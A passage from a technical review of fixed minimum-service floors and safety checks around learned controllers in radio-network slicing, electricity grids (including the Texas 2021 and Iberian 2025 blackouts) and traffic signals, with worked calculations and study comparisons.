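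After training, nearly all urgent messages arrived on time, and violations stayed close to zero as urgent traffic rose from 2 to 6 packets per slot. A simple rule that divides capacity in proportion to queue length delivered about 40% of urgent packets late. A fixed split, with a third of the spectrum for each slice, was also highly reliable and earned slightly more reward. Mohammadi and colleagues object that the fixed split reserves a third for urgent traffic at any load and ignores interference. That is a fair criticism of its efficiency, but nothing in their simulation suggests that the urgent messages needed a learned controller.

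They describe the result as a strict guarantee, but only the mathematical problem they set is strict. It requires an average of zero late messages, which allows none because the number can't be negative. Training only pushes the controller towards that target, using estimates from recent samples, and nothing checks its decisions afterwards. Even the rule that the shares may not exceed 100% is just a penalty in training.

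A simulation also can't show that the share of late packets is zero rather than very small. If 10,000 independent packets all arrive on time, the true share of late packets could still be as high as 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 are late takes about 300,000 packets with none late. Even then, the result applies only to traffic like that in the simulation, whereas a hard constraint also holds for traffic that nobody simulated.

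*SafeSlice* (2025), by Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, adds a check on each action. A second model, trained on examples, predicts whether a proposed division will keep delays within their limits. If it predicts a violation, the controller uses the nearest division that the model classes as safe. Because this filter is itself learned, it may approve a division that leaves the ambulances too little capacity in an emergency unlike its training examples.

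Hussain and colleagues present the most elaborate design and also test it against fixed rules. Once a second, an rApp decides how many PRBs and how much power to reserve for urgent traffic. Every 10 ms, one xApp assigns PRBs to urgent users and another assigns the rest to broadband users. A fixed procedure then uses cautious estimates of traffic and reception to check whether each urgent user will get a high enough rate. If a user would fall short, the procedure reassigns up to two PRBs from broadband to urgent traffic.

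The simulation covered one cell with 24 physical resource blocks (PRBs), six urgent users whose packets had a 5 ms deadline, and eight broadband users. The targets were for at most 5% of urgent packets to be late and for the worst-served broadband user to get at least 2 Mbit/s. Ten trained versions of the controller ran in 40 test environments, for six seconds each.

| Method | Late urgent packets | Total broadband rate (Mbit/s) | Worst-served broadband user (Mbit/s) |
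|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues' controller | 1.35% | 26.2 | 2.52 |
| Half the PRBs fixed for urgent traffic | 3.73% | 23.9 | 1.87 |
| The same, with slow broadband users first | 3.73% | 22.6 | 1.95 |
| *SafeSlice*, adapted | 4.22% | 6.1 | 0.48 |
| Learned slice budgets without a check | 7.03% | 29.8 | 2.34 |
| Joint learned scheduling, adapted | 30.08% | 8.8 | 0.00 |

The result for *SafeSlice* is weak evidence about the original, because Hussain and colleagues changed its user scheduler and acknowledge that their version does not meet all the criteria for a faithful copy. Their version left 37% of the PRBs unassigned because its objective rewards unused resources.

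The fixed rules are the more useful comparison. They came second on urgent traffic, ahead of all but one learned method. But about one urgent packet in 27 was late even with half the carrier reserved. The simulated traffic has random bursts and no token bucket, so no reserved rate could guarantee a maximum delay.

The new controller has a weaker guarantee than a floor. At the start of each 10 ms interval, the chance that a user passes the check and still gets too low a rate is at most 10.1%. This bound assumes that the estimates cover actual demand at least 90% of the time. They did so in 90.6% of all intervals, but in only 72.3% of those in which a burst began. The guarantee is therefore less reliable when traffic suddenly rises, which is when ambulances are likely to need it. If the shortfall is too large for two extra PRBs to fix, the procedure is best-effort only, with no guarantee.

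The check is still worth having. In a separate set of tests, turning it off raised the share of late packets from 2.64% to 7.06%. Keeping it on reduced broadband throughput by about 8%.

The design has a hard floor that gives each slice at least 2 of the 24 physical resource blocks (PRBs), whatever the trained networks propose. Even at the highest data rate in the simulation, two PRBs carry about 2,200 bits per slot. A single urgent user in a heavy burst sends about 2,050 bits, and there are six such users. The floor therefore prevents any slice from being completely starved, but it guarantees much less than the average results suggest.

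A larger floor might have improved the results in one of the tests, which had only four urgent and five broadband users. The fixed rules met both targets in 85% of runs and the learned controller in 81%. All of the learned controller's failures were on urgent traffic, although broadband had plenty of capacity. In 87% of periods, the rApp chose its smallest urgent budget, 6 PRBs, which a minimum of 8 would have prevented.

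The controller also performed worse on traffic it had not been trained for. When urgent bursts were 50% heavier than planned, 11.5% of urgent packets were late. The figure was 8.0% for a version trained without the extra penalties for the worst outcomes, even though some of those penalties were meant to protect urgent users.

### The case for learned sharing

Proponents of learned sharing argue that spectrum is scarce and fixed shares leave some of it unused. In *DRL-Based RAN Slicing with Efficient Inter-Slice Isolation in Tactical Wireless Networks*, Filali, Naboulsi and Kaddoum (2025) apply this argument to military networks, where bandwidth is especially scarce and conditions change quickly. They criticise earlier designs for letting slices hold more bandwidth than they need, arguing that the unused bandwidth forces the network to reassign resources more often and that each reassignment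 can disturb other slices.

Their controller therefore loses reward when a user gets less than the required rate or much more. This saves bandwidth but discourages the controller from keeping spare capacity that could absorb a sudden emergency. Filali and colleagues also set a minimum and maximum fraction for each slice, so that a few slices cannot take everything, and the controller learns within these fixed limits.

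The controller built by Hussain and colleagues carried 9% more broadband traffic than the better of the fixed rules for broadband, gave the worst-served user 35% more, and had fewer late urgent packets. With 24 PRBs, it met both targets in 84% of runs, compared with 42.5% for the best fixed rule. With 51 PRBs the figures were 99% and 95%, and with 11 PRBs no method met both targets. Learned sharing seems to help most when capacity is just about sufficient, which is common in a busy cell.

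The efficiency argument applies mostly to large dedicated shares and is not a strong argument against a minimum share. In the 273-PRB example, other slices can borrow everything except the 14 dedicated PRBs. If the operator sets the dedicated share to zero, no PRB has to sit idle for the ambulances. The minimum then takes capacity from other slices only when the ambulances use it, although the operator still cannot promise the same 55 PRBs to another customer.

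### An attack on a learned slice scheduler

A scheduler that keeps learning in service can also learn from events caused by an attacker. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated an attacker who cannot access the scheduler but can disrupt a limited part of the radio traffic. The disrupted transmissions fail, and the failures also lower the reward the scheduler learns from, which can lead it to make worse decisions.

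The simulated cell has 11 resource blocks per slot. The broadband slice needs five, the urgent slice three and the sensor slice one. Without the attack, all three almost always met their service targets. Under attack, the urgent and sensor slices missed theirs much more often, while broadband was little affected. The attacker could disrupt only five blocks at a time, and the two small slices together use four, so hitting both caused more violations than hitting broadband alone. Small slices for critical users may be attractive targets because an attacker with limited capacity can disrupt several at once.

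After the attack stopped, the scheduler gradually returned to its earlier performance. Broadband recovered fastest, and the urgent and sensor slices took longer.

A fixed minimum would have only partly helped. The three slices need 9 blocks in total and the cell has 11, so a scheduler could have served all three in every slot. A minimum of 3 blocks for the urgent slice would have stopped the scheduler from neglecting it in response to the misleading rewards, but any reserved block that the attacker disrupted would still have delivered no data.

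Tashman and Cherkaoui do not report how much of the damage came from lost transmissions and how much from bad decisions. Running the same attack against a fixed scheduler that always serves all three slices would help separate the two. If most violations remained, a floor would be little use against this attack, though it would probably still speed up recovery, because the urgent slice would have its blocks from the first slot after the attack. The service targets are measured over the previous 20 slots, so violations could clear soon after that.

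A floor is more useful against attacks that corrupt the scheduler's data. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite earlier studies in which attackers poisoned the training data of an xApp, or had a malicious cell report false measurements to gain more resource blocks. Transmissions still work during these attacks, and the harm comes from the scheduler's decisions. A 20% minimum would keep the ambulances' PRBs available however badly the scheduler had been misled, as long as the base station measures the ambulances' demand itself rather than relying on the falsified reports.

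## Reserves, protected loads and load shedding in electricity

A shortage of generation can bring down a whole power grid, whereas a shortage of radio blocks in a mobile network makes some users wait. The grid is vulnerable because everything connected to it shares one frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When consumers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, protective relays disconnect generators to save them from damage, which makes the shortage worse.

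Grid engineers use three kinds of floor. They hold back some generating capacity as a reserve, keep a minimum charge in batteries that serve critical loads, and install relays that automatically disconnect ordinary customers but leave listed circuits connected. In the table, a dispatcher is the person or program that decides how much each plant or battery produces.

| Floor | Who sets it | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Could a learned dispatcher override it? |
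|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reserve | Grid operator, under reliability rules | A fall in frequency, or an operator's order | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if nothing else checks its schedule |
| Minimum battery charge | Owner of the site or the battery | Stored energy reaches the minimum | Usually within a second or so | Yes, if it can change the setting or command the battery directly |
| Automatic load shedding | Grid operator sets the amounts, local network companies choose the circuits | Frequency drops below a set level | A fraction of a second | No, unless it can change the relay settings or the list of circuits |

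### Generating reserve

Operating reserve is capacity that the dispatcher leaves unused so that other plants can replace one that fails. The usual standard requires the grid to survive the loss of any single plant or line.

Suppose a small grid has four plants of 300 MW each and a demand of 850 MW. With all four running, any three can meet demand if the fourth fails. A learned dispatcher rewarded for low cost might shut one plant down and run the other three at about 283 MW each, which still meets demand. If one of those three then trips, the other two can produce at most 600 MW, and the grid is 250 MW short.

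The rule also needs a time limit, because a plant cannot raise its output instantly. Let *Pᵢ* be the output of plant *i*, *Mᵢ* its maximum and *vᵢ* the rate at which it can increase. To replace plant *i* within a time *τ*, the grid needs

Σ (over the other running plants *j*) min(*Mⱼ* − *Pⱼ*, *vⱼτ*) ≥ *Pᵢ*

If one of the four plants fails while all are producing 212.5 MW, the other three have 262.5 MW of unused capacity, more than the 212.5 MW they have to replace. But if each can add only 10 MW per minute, together they add 150 MW in the first five minutes. A faster source, such as batteries, has to supply the other 62.5 MW.

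A separate program can check this inequality for every schedule the learned dispatcher proposes. Like the filter for the train, it has to look ahead, because a schedule can become unsafe long before anyone can correct it. On the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator asked for an extra gas plant to help steady the voltage. The quickest suitable plant needed an hour and a half to start, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), and the grid collapsed before then.

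Operators have little experience using such a check with a learned dispatcher, because learned systems in grid control rooms still mostly give advice. But an operator could test the check on its current schedules before letting a learned program write them.

### A minimum charge for critical loads

A grid operator's reserve is shared by every customer, whereas a minimum battery charge can protect a single building. Take a hospital whose critical equipment draws 50 kW and has to run for 4 hours without the grid. It needs 200 kWh. Some energy turns into heat on the way out of the battery, so at a discharge efficiency of 95% the battery must hold

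200 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 211 kWh

The general formula for the floor is *E*₀ = *Pt*/*η*, where *P* is the critical load, *t* the time it must run and *η* the discharge efficiency.

While the grid is working, a learned controller can use the rest of the battery to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. A fixed rule limits how fast it may discharge. If the battery now holds *E* and the controller decides again after a time *Δt*, the most it may draw is

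*η*(*E* − *E*₀)/*Δt*

or zero if this is negative. With 220 kWh in the battery and a decision every quarter of an hour, that is about 36 kW. If the controller asks for 100 kW, it gets 36.

The floor guarantees an amount of energy, and how long that energy lasts depends on the load. The load could rise to 80 kW if the hospital opened another operating theatre, or if an electrician connected 30 kW of car chargers to the protected circuit. The same 211 kWh would then last 2.5 hours. To still last 4 hours at 80 kW, the battery would need to hold about 337 kWh. It would also need an inverter (the device that turns its direct current into alternating current) rated for at least 80 kW, however much energy it stores.

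A floor set as a percentage shrinks as the battery ages. In a new 500 kWh battery, 42% is 210 kWh. Once the capacity has faded to 400 kWh, 42% is 168 kWh, which supplies the original 50 kW load for about 3 hours and 12 minutes. Setting the floor in kilowatt-hours avoids this, although the battery still has to measure its charge correctly. If the reading is 25 kWh too high, the hospital loses nearly half an hour of supply.

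The hardest case is just after an outage, when the hospital has used the reserve and the battery is nearly empty. A rule that only forbids discharging below 211 kWh does not refill the battery. A learned controller could obey it and still wait until night to recharge with cheaper electricity, leaving the hospital with almost no backup all day. The rule therefore also has to force charging whenever the battery is below the floor. At 100 kW and a charging efficiency of 95%, refilling the reserve takes about 2.2 hours.

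The floor keeps 200 kWh of usable energy out of each day's trading. If the controller would otherwise earn €0.10 per kWh from the difference between cheap and expensive hours, the owner gives up about €20 a day. That seems a modest price for four hours of power in a hospital, but the owner may feel differently during months without an outage, so it is better if the controller's operator cannot lower the floor.

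### How automatic load shedding works

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In the automatic version, relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of load in stages as it falls. Grid engineers call this under-frequency load shedding or, in Europe, low-frequency demand disconnection. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, reports in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that some smaller island grids also respond to how fast the frequency is falling.

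The EU's 2017 code for grid emergencies sets the load-shedding stages for continental Europe. The first relays must act at 49 Hz and disconnect 5% of the load. By 48 Hz, the relays must be able to disconnect about 45% in total, in at least six steps. An operator could meet this with one step of 5% and five steps of 8%.

Suppose a grid with 10,000 MW of load loses 1,500 MW of generation and has no reserve left. The first step removes 500 MW and the second 800 MW, which still leaves a shortage of 200 MW. The frequency keeps falling until the third step removes another 800 MW. The relays have now disconnected 2,100 MW, or 600 MW more than the shortage, so the frequency recovers and the remaining generators reduce their output. (In practice consumption also drops a little at a lower frequency, so the relays may need to disconnect less.)

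Each load-shedding relay acts on its own measurement and needs no message from a control room, so a learned dispatcher can't stop it from acting. The dispatcher can, however, make the relays act more often. If it uses up the reserve to save fuel, the next plant failure leads directly to load shedding. The dispatcher's owner saves money while the disconnected customers lose power, which is a good reason to enforce the reserve separately from the dispatcher.

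This scheme protects particular users through its list of spared circuits. The local network company leaves the relays off feeders that serve hospitals, water works and similar sites. The protection is rather crude because a feeder is a power line that supplies a neighbourhood or a group of large customers. Houses on the hospital's feeder also keep their power, while someone with a home ventilator on an ordinary feeder may lose it.

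If relays must be able to disconnect 45% of the load, at most 55% can be on protected circuits. Each circuit added to the protected list also makes the remaining customers more likely to lose power.

### What rooftop solar does to a fixed scheme

A shedding scheme assumes that disconnecting a feeder reduces demand. Rooftop solar panels can make this false, because the relay disconnects the panels along with the houses. Take five feeders that all belong to one shedding stage and each supply 10 MW of consumption. At night the stage removes 50 MW. On a sunny afternoon it might look like this:

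| Feeder | Consumption (MW) | Rooftop solar (MW) | Relief from disconnecting it (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| E | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Total | 50 | 42 | 8 |

The relays disconnect all five neighbourhoods and reduce the shortage by only 8 MW. Disconnecting feeders D and E increases the shortage, because they were sending power to the rest of the grid.

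One remedy is reverse-power blocking, which prevents a relay from disconnecting a feeder that is exporting power. In the example, D and E would stay connected and the relief would double to 16 MW. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel investigating the Iberian blackout recommended modernising load shedding to account for small generators, and mentioned this method as an option.

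Blocking prevents the worst outcome, but the stage still provides 34 MW less relief than it does at night, and the operator has to make up the difference on other feeders. EPRI reports that over the past five years, load shedding in major events around the world has tended to disconnect less load than expected. Its explanations include changed patterns of demand, the growth of small generators, and the tendency of some of these generators to switch off when the frequency changes rapidly. When they do, houses that had been using their own solar power start drawing from the grid just as the relays are disconnecting load.

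Many operators used to check at most once a year how much load their relays could disconnect, usually for the hour of peak demand. Some now display the amount currently available in the control room. Others have redesigned their schemes to adapt to conditions, for instance by moving feeders between stages as solar output changes during the day.

In an adaptive scheme, a learned program could also easily become part of the floor itself. A program that predicts solar output could choose better feeders than those on a fixed list, but a bad choice would weaken the grid's last line of defence. The operator can contain this risk by having the relays accept a new selection only if it contains no protected feeder and the measured load on its feeders adds up to the required amount. Otherwise the relays keep the previous selection, or switch to a stored one if the previous one no longer meets the requirement.

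### Texas, February 2021

Two recent failures show how these floors behave in a real emergency. No learned controller caused either of them.

In February 2021, a cold front reached Texas and the south-central United States. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets US reliability standards (NERC), reports that 1,045 generating units in the region had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts from 8 to 20 February. In the area run by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded, 69,871 MW.

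An ordinary operating reserve covers the loss of one or two large plants, so it could not have covered this event. ERCOT's reserve fell below acceptable levels shortly after midnight on 15 February. At 12:15 a.m. ERCOT declared the first stage of an energy emergency, which allowed it to call on customers who had agreed to reduce their use. Three minutes later the frequency began to leave its normal range.

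At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect 1,000 MW of customer load, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW. Generators kept failing, and the grid's frequency fell so low that protective relays would disconnect about 17,000 MW of generation if it stayed there for nine minutes, possibly blacking out the whole grid. The frequency recovered after more than four minutes.

This was manual load shedding, in which grid operators order an amount of load to be cut and utilities choose which circuits to disconnect. It reached 20,000 MW by the evening of 15 February and lasted nearly three days. Together with the 3,418 MW disconnected by two neighbouring operators, it was the largest controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon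 monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80–130 billion.

Load shedding saved the grid from collapse, but FERC and NERC found that it also cut power to gas facilities that were critical for supplying fuel to generators. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity for pumps, compressors and controls, and many were missing from the utilities' lists of critical loads. With less gas, generators produced less electricity, so operators had to disconnect more customers.

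A short calculation shows how this feedback works. Suppose that for each megawatt of load the operators disconnect, the loss of gas later removes *g* megawatts of generation. To cover a shortage of *D*, they first disconnect *D*, then *gD* to make up for the lost generation, then *g*²*D*, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total is

*D*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *D*/(1 − *g*)

For a shortage of 10,000 MW, a *g* of 0.1 raises the total load shed to about 11,100 MW, and a *g* of 0.5 raises it to 20,000 MW. If the utilities avoid cutting power to every gas site that power plants depend on, *g* is zero.

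Nobody can work out the value for Texas from these totals, because gas sites also lost power when ice and wind brought down lines. Load shedding did not start the gas shortage. Wells began to fail on about 7 February, roughly a week before the first customers were disconnected, and freezing caused much of this. At the lowest point, on 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January level.

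Freezing caused 44.2% of the generator outages, output reductions and failed starts, and problems with the gas supply caused 27.3%. Protecting every gas site from load shedding would have helped with some of the gas supply problems but none of the freezing. In 81% of the cases where cold stopped a generator, the temperature was still above the minimum that the unit was supposed to withstand.

The list of protected circuits thus worked as intended, and the harm came from what was missing from it. Wrong or incomplete labels can defeat any floor, but in electricity they can also reduce the total supply, whereas leaving a user out of the base station's protected class doesn't reduce the number of blocks.

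Even listed users sometimes lost power. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. FERC and NERC also report that utilities had trouble rotating outages among customers while avoiding the circuits needed for automatic shedding. If 25% of the load is on automatic relays and another 30% is protected, only 45% is left to rotate. Cutting 30% of the total load then keeps two-thirds of the remaining customers off at any one time, so an outage meant to last an hour can easily last all day.

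### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that both lost all of their load, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the collapse as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

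Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can coils called shunt reactors. A lightly loaded power line produces more reactive power than it uses, which raises the voltage.

Most wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced. A solar plant that absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 Mvar when it reduces its output to 50 MW, and the voltage rises. A plant in voltage-control mode would respond to the rising voltage by absorbing more. Spanish rules at the time required renewable plants to use the fixed setting. Many could have controlled voltage instead, since Spain had required that capability for years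 without using it, as EPRI (2025) noted in slides prepared for ERCOT.

Shortly after noon, power on the Iberian grid swung back and forth for about five minutes, and then again for three. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spanish exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low, and they had to reconnect each one by hand. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

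The voltage then rose quickly. Power Magazine's account of the final report gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
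| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more of them to trip. At the ratio in the example above, losing 727 MW would remove about 145 Mvar of absorption. There was very little margin because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that same voltage. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

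As generation was lost, the frequency fell, to 48 Hz according to Carbon Brief, and automatic load-shedding relays in both countries disconnected customers. The panel found that the schemes had worked as required. ENTSO-E says they could not stop the blackout because overvoltage drove it, and the schemes were designed for a shortage of generation.

Disconnecting customers may even have made the voltage problem worse, because voltage rises further when the lines carry less power. EPRI describes this as a general weakness of load shedding on grids with poor voltage control, but does not claim to have measured the effect in Spain. The panel's simulations do not indicate that the outcome depended on it. The cascade had been under way for more than 20 seconds by the time the frequency was low enough to trigger the relays.

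More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The missing reserve was therefore one measured in megavars, which spare megawatts could not replace. More inertia would not have been enough either. Inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, slows a fall in frequency, but in the panel's simulations Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with more of it.

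Spain had something like a floor for voltage control. Each day Red Eléctrica set the minimum number of conventional plants that had to run for this purpose. On 28 April that number was the lowest of the year so far, according to EPRI, and one plant that had dropped out the night before was not replaced. Red Eléctrica says that the scheduled plants should have been enough, but that they absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

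Neither account is neutral, because Red Eléctrica ran the grid, and Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. The panel's leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, and its findings support part of each account. It found that several large conventional plants met their reactive-power target less than 75% of the time, but also that the rules set no response time and no financial penalty for falling short. A floor that requires a minimum number of plants works only if those plants deliver the reactive power expected of them, so an operator should measure how many megavars each one delivers.

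The inequality for operating reserve could be rewritten for this purpose to require that, for every plant that might trip, other plants nearby have enough unused capacity to absorb the reactive power it had been absorbing. They need to be nearby because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. A plant in the north of Spain can replace megawatts lost in Badajoz but is of little help with the voltage there.

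Some repairs are under way. In June 2025 Spain changed its rules to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to pv Europe, although full implementation was to take several more months. The panel also wants shunt reactors to switch automatically. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and the final cascade took less time than an operator needs to reconnect a reactor.

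Solar plants and batteries can change their output within seconds, and Red Eléctrica complains that solar plants already do so when market prices move. A learned dispatcher trained to earn money from prices would probably do this more often and more precisely, and many copies could react to the same price at once. Such a dispatcher could maintain every reserve and minimum charge described above and still disturb the voltage. The panel also recommends smoothing these changes through connection rules or controller settings. For example, a fixed limit of 10 MW per minute on a 100 MW plant would spread a 50 MW cut over five minutes, regardless of the dispatcher's commands.

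## Minimum service in road signals and railways

Only some streams of traffic can cross a junction safely together, so a traffic signal gives green to one compatible group after another. Here, a phase means one such group and its turn of green. A learned controller usually decides which phase comes next, how long the current green lasts, or both. Fixed rules in other equipment limit both choices.

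### The time between greens

The most detailed national rules cover the change from one phase to the next. The United States has a Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, and Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's edition of the part on signals, gives these values:

| Interval | Value | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 to 6 s | Recommended |
| All-red after the yellow | Up to 6 s at most junctions | Recommended |
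| Walk sign | At least 7 s, or 4 s where pedestrians do not need 7 | Recommended |
| Pedestrian clearance | Time to cross at 3.5 feet per second | Recommended |
| Steady "don't walk" before conflicting traffic starts | At least 2 s | Required |

How long a yellow light should last depends on the speed of traffic. A driver at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 87 metres to stop. A driver slightly closer than that has to keep going, and takes up to 4.3 seconds to reach the line. If the yellow lasts only 3 seconds, a driver 70 metres away can neither stop in time nor reach the line before red. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36–50% and all crashes by 8–14%.

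A controller rewarded for throughput would gain by shortening the yellow, because fewer cars cross during yellow than during green. The manual prevents this by requiring the yellow to last the same time in every cycle of a timing plan. Yellow times may differ between plans, however, so if a learned controller chooses the plan, an engineer has to check the yellow time in each plan it can choose.

Pedestrians often need more time than cars. On a crossing 60 feet wide, the walk sign shows for 7 seconds, and a person who steps off at the last moment needs another 17. Conflicting traffic should therefore wait at least 24 seconds after the walk sign appears. If yellow and all-red take 5 of those seconds, the parallel traffic needs 19 seconds of green. A minimum green of 10 seconds may be enough for cars, but it is too short when a pedestrian has pressed the button. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet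 per second covers only 43 feet in those 17 seconds. Wisconsin DOT advises engineers to consider designing for a lower walking speed where slower people often cross.

### The conflict monitor

A separate device in the signal cabinet, the conflict monitor, checks what the lamps show. *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, Eberle Design's manual for an older model, describes how the monitor measures voltages at the lamp-wire terminals and looks for conflicting green, yellow or walk signals. It also detects yellows shorter than 2.7 seconds, according to Eberle Design's *EDI NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual*. Because the monitor measures the output, it catches a dangerous display whether the cause is a neural network, a bug in the timing program or a damaged switch.

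When the monitor finds a fault, it makes the signal flash. Florida's transport department requires the change to happen immediately, without a clearance interval. The Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red in every direction, which drivers treat as a stop sign. Wisconsin's manual requires the flashing to continue even if a technician removes both the controller and the monitor.

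Flashing red makes every driver stop, so a busy junction handles far fewer cars. A learned controller that could set its own yellows might repeatedly trigger flashing red without causing a collision. The monitor also can't detect starvation, such as a side road whose signal stays red all day, because the lamps are working, nothing conflicts with them and no yellow is too short.

### The longest wait for a green

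Suppose a junction has four phases, A to D, and a minimum green of 10 seconds. The controller's reward is the number of vehicles it serves. If two cars are waiting at D, the controller can leave them there all afternoon by alternating between A and B. This doesn't violate the minimum, which only guarantees that D will stay green for 10 seconds once the controller has chosen it.

A maximum green of 40 seconds doesn't help D either, because the controller can leave A after 40 seconds, serve B and return to A. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) uses limits of this kind in a simulation. A learned program requests the next green phase every 4 seconds. A separate phase controller enforces a minimum green of 20 seconds and a maximum of 50, and inserts a 3-second yellow at each change. These limits control the length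 of each green but don't by themselves force the program to request every phase.

The missing rule is that the signal must serve every waiting phase in turn. With *n* phases, a maximum green of *G* and a changeover time of *c* (yellow plus all-red), the wait from the end of one green to the start of the next is at most

(*n* − 1)*G* + *nc*

For four phases, with *G* = 40 s and *c* = 5 s, this gives 3 × 40 + 4 × 5 = 140 seconds, whatever the controller does.

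*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) fixes the order in this way and lets the learned program choose only the length of each green, from 15 to 60 seconds. At a four-phase junction with 5-second changeovers, these limits would allow a wait of up to 200 seconds.

Many signals skip a phase when no one is waiting, so the minimum service rule depends on detectors. If a loop in the road fails to register a bicycle, the cyclist can wait indefinitely. An engineer can avoid this by having the signal serve the phase in every cycle, though it will then sometimes give green time to an empty road.

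The 140-second limit applies to the wait for the next green, but a driver at the back of a long queue may need several greens. If one car per lane crosses every 2 seconds, a 10-second green serves five cars per lane. A controller that gives phase D its minimum green and every other phase its maximum has a cycle of 150 seconds, so D can serve 120 cars per lane per hour. If 150 cars per lane arrive each hour, the queue in each lane grows by 30 cars an hour. As with data traffic, limiting each driver's delay also requires a limit on arrivals.

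### Forbidden events and required events

The yellow time and the ban on conflicting greens are safety rules, which forbid an event. The 140-second limit is a service rule, which requires an event to happen in time. A signal that stays red in all directions never shows conflicting greens, but it lets nobody through. Stopping everything is therefore often a good response to a safety fault, but it is the failure that a service rule is meant to prevent.

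A liveness property is a requirement that something must eventually happen. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that enforces both safety and liveness on an already trained policy. The filter keeps the system out of forbidden states and shifts the policy's probabilities towards actions that lead to the required event. An operator can change the strength of this shift while the system runs. A stronger shift brings about the required event more often but departs further from the policy's original behaviour.

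Anand and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to certain squares while collecting rewards elsewhere. Their method needs a map of the possible moves but no access to the policy's inner workings. It guarantees that the robot will eventually return but sets no time limit, so a traffic signal under the same kind of rule could keep a driver waiting two hours for a green light.

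With a deadline, the service rule becomes easier to enforce, because "phase D has waited more than 140 seconds" is an event that a filter can forbid. The filter has to act early, though, like the train filter described earlier. Let *g* be the minimum green, and let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the time each waiting phase has left before its deadline, shortest first. If the current green ended now and each waiting phase got only its minimum, the *j*-th phase would turn green after *jc* + (*j* − 1)*g*. The current green may therefore continue only while

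*jc* + (*j* − 1)*g* ≤ *rⱼ* for every *j*

and the filter applies the same test before it accepts the controller's choice of next phase.

Suppose the three waiting phases have 20, 25 and 80 seconds left, with a minimum green of *g* = 10 s and a changeover of *c* = 5 s. The current green must end within 5 seconds. The first waiting phase alone would allow 15 seconds, but the second can start only after two changeovers and the first phase's minimum green, which take 20 of its 25 seconds.

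This filter keeps the 140-second limit and gives the controller more freedom than the fixed order. If the other three phases have just had 10-second greens, the controller can keep A green for 100 seconds, compared with 40 under the fixed order. However, the program is more complicated to check, and *g* is longer whenever pedestrians are waiting. At a small junction the fixed order is probably good enough.

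Training for fairness gives a weaker result. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) defines fairness as equal average green time across lanes and makes it a constraint in training. Two roads could each get half an hour of green per hour in a single block and still be equal on average, though drivers on each road could wait half an hour for a green light.

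### Learned control on real roads

The best-documented deployment controls speed-limit signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 67 learned controllers, each of which chooses a limit from 30 to 70 mph for its gantry every 30 seconds. The system started on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in six months.

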